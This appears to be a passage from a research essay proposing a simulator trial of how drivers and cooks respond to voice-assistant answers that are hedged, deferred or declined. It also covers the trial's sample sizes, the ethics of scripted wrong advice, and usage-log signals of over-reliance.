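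A developer deciding what to fix needs to know how much harm each problem does. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. A rough signal detection version of this analysis for Norby's evidence-sentence group suggests that listeners lost only about 6 cents of a possible $2.70 by accepting too readily. Their implied average bonus was $1.38, and the best threshold would have raised it to $1.44. Those listeners therefore needed better evidence, and telling them to be more sceptical would have helped very little.

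### A trial with a second task

None of the experiments described here had people do a driving or cooking task while using a voice assistant whose answers varied in both correctness and stated uncertainty. Bond and colleagues studied drivers who talked with a ChatGPT-based assistant. They warn that a false answer could distract a driver or prompt an unsafe decision, but leave this problem to future work.

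A trial could put participants in a driving simulator and have them ask an assistant for help with 60 decisions over an hour, such as which exit to take or whether a car park is open. The assistant would answer 54 correctly and six incorrectly. A scripted confidence estimate would mark ten answers as doubtful, and four of those would be wrong, as would two of the other 50. Every group would hear those 50 as plain answers, and only the ten doubtful ones would differ between groups.

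| Group | Doubtful answer about a car park |
|---|---|
| Plain | "The station car park is open." |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think the station car park is open." |
| One reason | "The station car park is open, according to last year's timetable." |
| Deferred | "I'll give you the parking details when you've stopped." |
| Declined | "I can't confirm that. Please check the sign at the entrance." |

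Scripting the assistant's doubt matters because an ordinary model's hedges may be too unreliable to show whether hedging helps. In *Wrong with Confidence*, unprompted hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If listeners ignored hedges like those, researchers couldn't tell whether spoken hedging had failed or listeners had correctly learned that these hedges meant little. A later trial could use a real assistant's confidence estimates.

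Participants would also answer different questions in a second session while parked, and half would do this session first. Comparing the sessions would show whether a hedge that helps an attentive listener still helps a busy one. In a cooking version, participants could manage several timed pans instead of driving, and they could check labels or thermometers but would have to leave the stove to do so.

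The main outcome should be the points participants earn from their actions, with G and L varying between questions. Acceptance rates can't be the main outcome for all five groups because a participant has no answer to accept when the assistant declines. Someone who then guesses correctly should earn the same points as someone who followed a right answer. In the deferred group, researchers should also record how many people return for the information and whether it is still useful by then.

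Participants should be able to answer "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people said this less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Adding stakes didn't significantly change that effect. Points for accuracy are still worth including, but researchers shouldn't expect them to make participants as careful as they would be when cooking for their families.

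### How many people the trial would need

Rare errors make the trial large. Suppose participants accept 40% of wrong answers in the plain group, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate in another group at the usual 5% significance level. For independent answers, each group needs about

7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

wrong answers, where a and b are the two acceptance rates. Detecting a fall to 30% takes about 353. One person's answers aren't independent, though, because some people are more trusting than others. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 between a person's decisions, which is a guess that a pilot study should replace.

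| Fall in acceptance of wrong answers | 30 of 60 answers wrong | 6 of 60 wrong | 3 of 60 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 34% | 132 people per group | 253 | 405 |
| 40% to 30% | 46 people per group | 89 | 142 |

With six wrong answers per person, a study with five groups would need about 445 people to detect the larger fall. Correcting for four comparisons with the plain group raises this to about 630. Even the larger fall is ambitious, because the assistant would hedge on only four of the six wrong answers. If acceptance of the other two didn't change, acceptance of those four would have to fall from 40% to 25%.

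A practical way to observe enough wrong answers is to test several hundred people on a simple driving task at home, then test the two or three best designs in a full simulator. Making half the answers wrong would save money, but participants would learn to distrust the assistant, and the study is about people who usually get good advice. Longer sessions would also produce more errors, but they would tire the participants.

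Six wrong answers are also too few to calculate a useful d′ for one person. If someone accepts none, the formula gives infinity, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the count of each outcome. Even then, accepting one wrong answer instead of none lowers that person's d′ by about 0.67. The trial needs many different wrong answers, because some are much more convincing than others, as Norby's were.

On the road, Monk and colleagues found a moderate difference in missed signals (0.63 standard deviations) between talking with Gemini Live and following a map. A two-second hedge would have a far smaller effect. At the earlier estimate of one extra missed signal per 13 hedges, ten hedges in an hour would add less than one miss across about 900 signals. Averaging over the whole drive would hide an effect this small, so researchers should time some signals to occur during hedges and compare how often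 drivers miss them with how often they miss signals at the same points in answers without hedges.

### Limits on giving wrong advice

Participants should know beforehand that the assistant makes mistakes, as users of real assistants usually do, but not which answers are wrong. The mistakes must therefore be harmless. A driver who takes a wrong exit in a simulator loses points, but on a real road the mistake could lead to a sudden lane change. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) describes an assistant that recommended immediate braking when asked about a lane-change warning light. Researchers would need a simulator to study whether drivers obey such advice. In a cooking trial, nobody should eat food prepared on the assistant's advice.

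Participants might also remember a false answer and use it at home. *Debriefing works* reports that researchers successfully retracted false news stories after a study. But someone may need a cooking temperature weeks later, so researchers should give participants the correct answers in writing as well as debriefing them. Inventing the town, car parks and product labels would avoid most of this risk. It would also stop participants from using the background knowledge that helps people catch mistakes in ordinary life, so the trial might overstate how often people accept mistakes.

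### Signals from ordinary use

Developers can study how people use a released assistant without deliberately giving anyone wrong advice. The most obvious signals are repeated questions, corrections, and later checks on a phone or other screen, but each is ambiguous. For example, users may repeat a question because they doubted the answer, didn't hear it, or forgot it. They may also rephrase a question several times after hearing "I can't confirm that", so an assistant that declines more often could produce more repeats even when it was right to decline.

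Users correct only the mistakes they notice, so a count of corrections misses the rest. They may not correct a wrong answer that sounds fluent, and a good hedge may raise the count by prompting them to check the answer. Corrections can also fall because users have stopped asking the kinds of questions that went wrong, as some of Baughan and colleagues' participants did.

Users' later checks of an answer seem closer to the behaviour a hedge should encourage, but more checking isn't always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, displays of doubt changed how much people checked but didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Logs also miss what people do outside the assistant, such as a cook reading the label or a driver using ChatGPT in CarPlay taking a particular exit.

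A developer can make these signals more useful by auditing a random sample of answers for correctness. If a new hedge raises the share of answers that users check from 10% to 15%, the developer has to compare the increase for wrong answers with the increase for correct ones to learn whether users are checking the answers that most need it. This requires a large sample, because if 5% of answers are wrong, 1,000 audited answers contain only about 50 errors.

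The developer should also assign wordings at random, because people who ask questions with uncertain answers may differ from those who ask easy ones. When users ask for a tarragon substitute, half could hear an answer with "probably" and half the same answer without it. Everyone who asks whether chicken is cooked should still hear the advice to use a thermometer.
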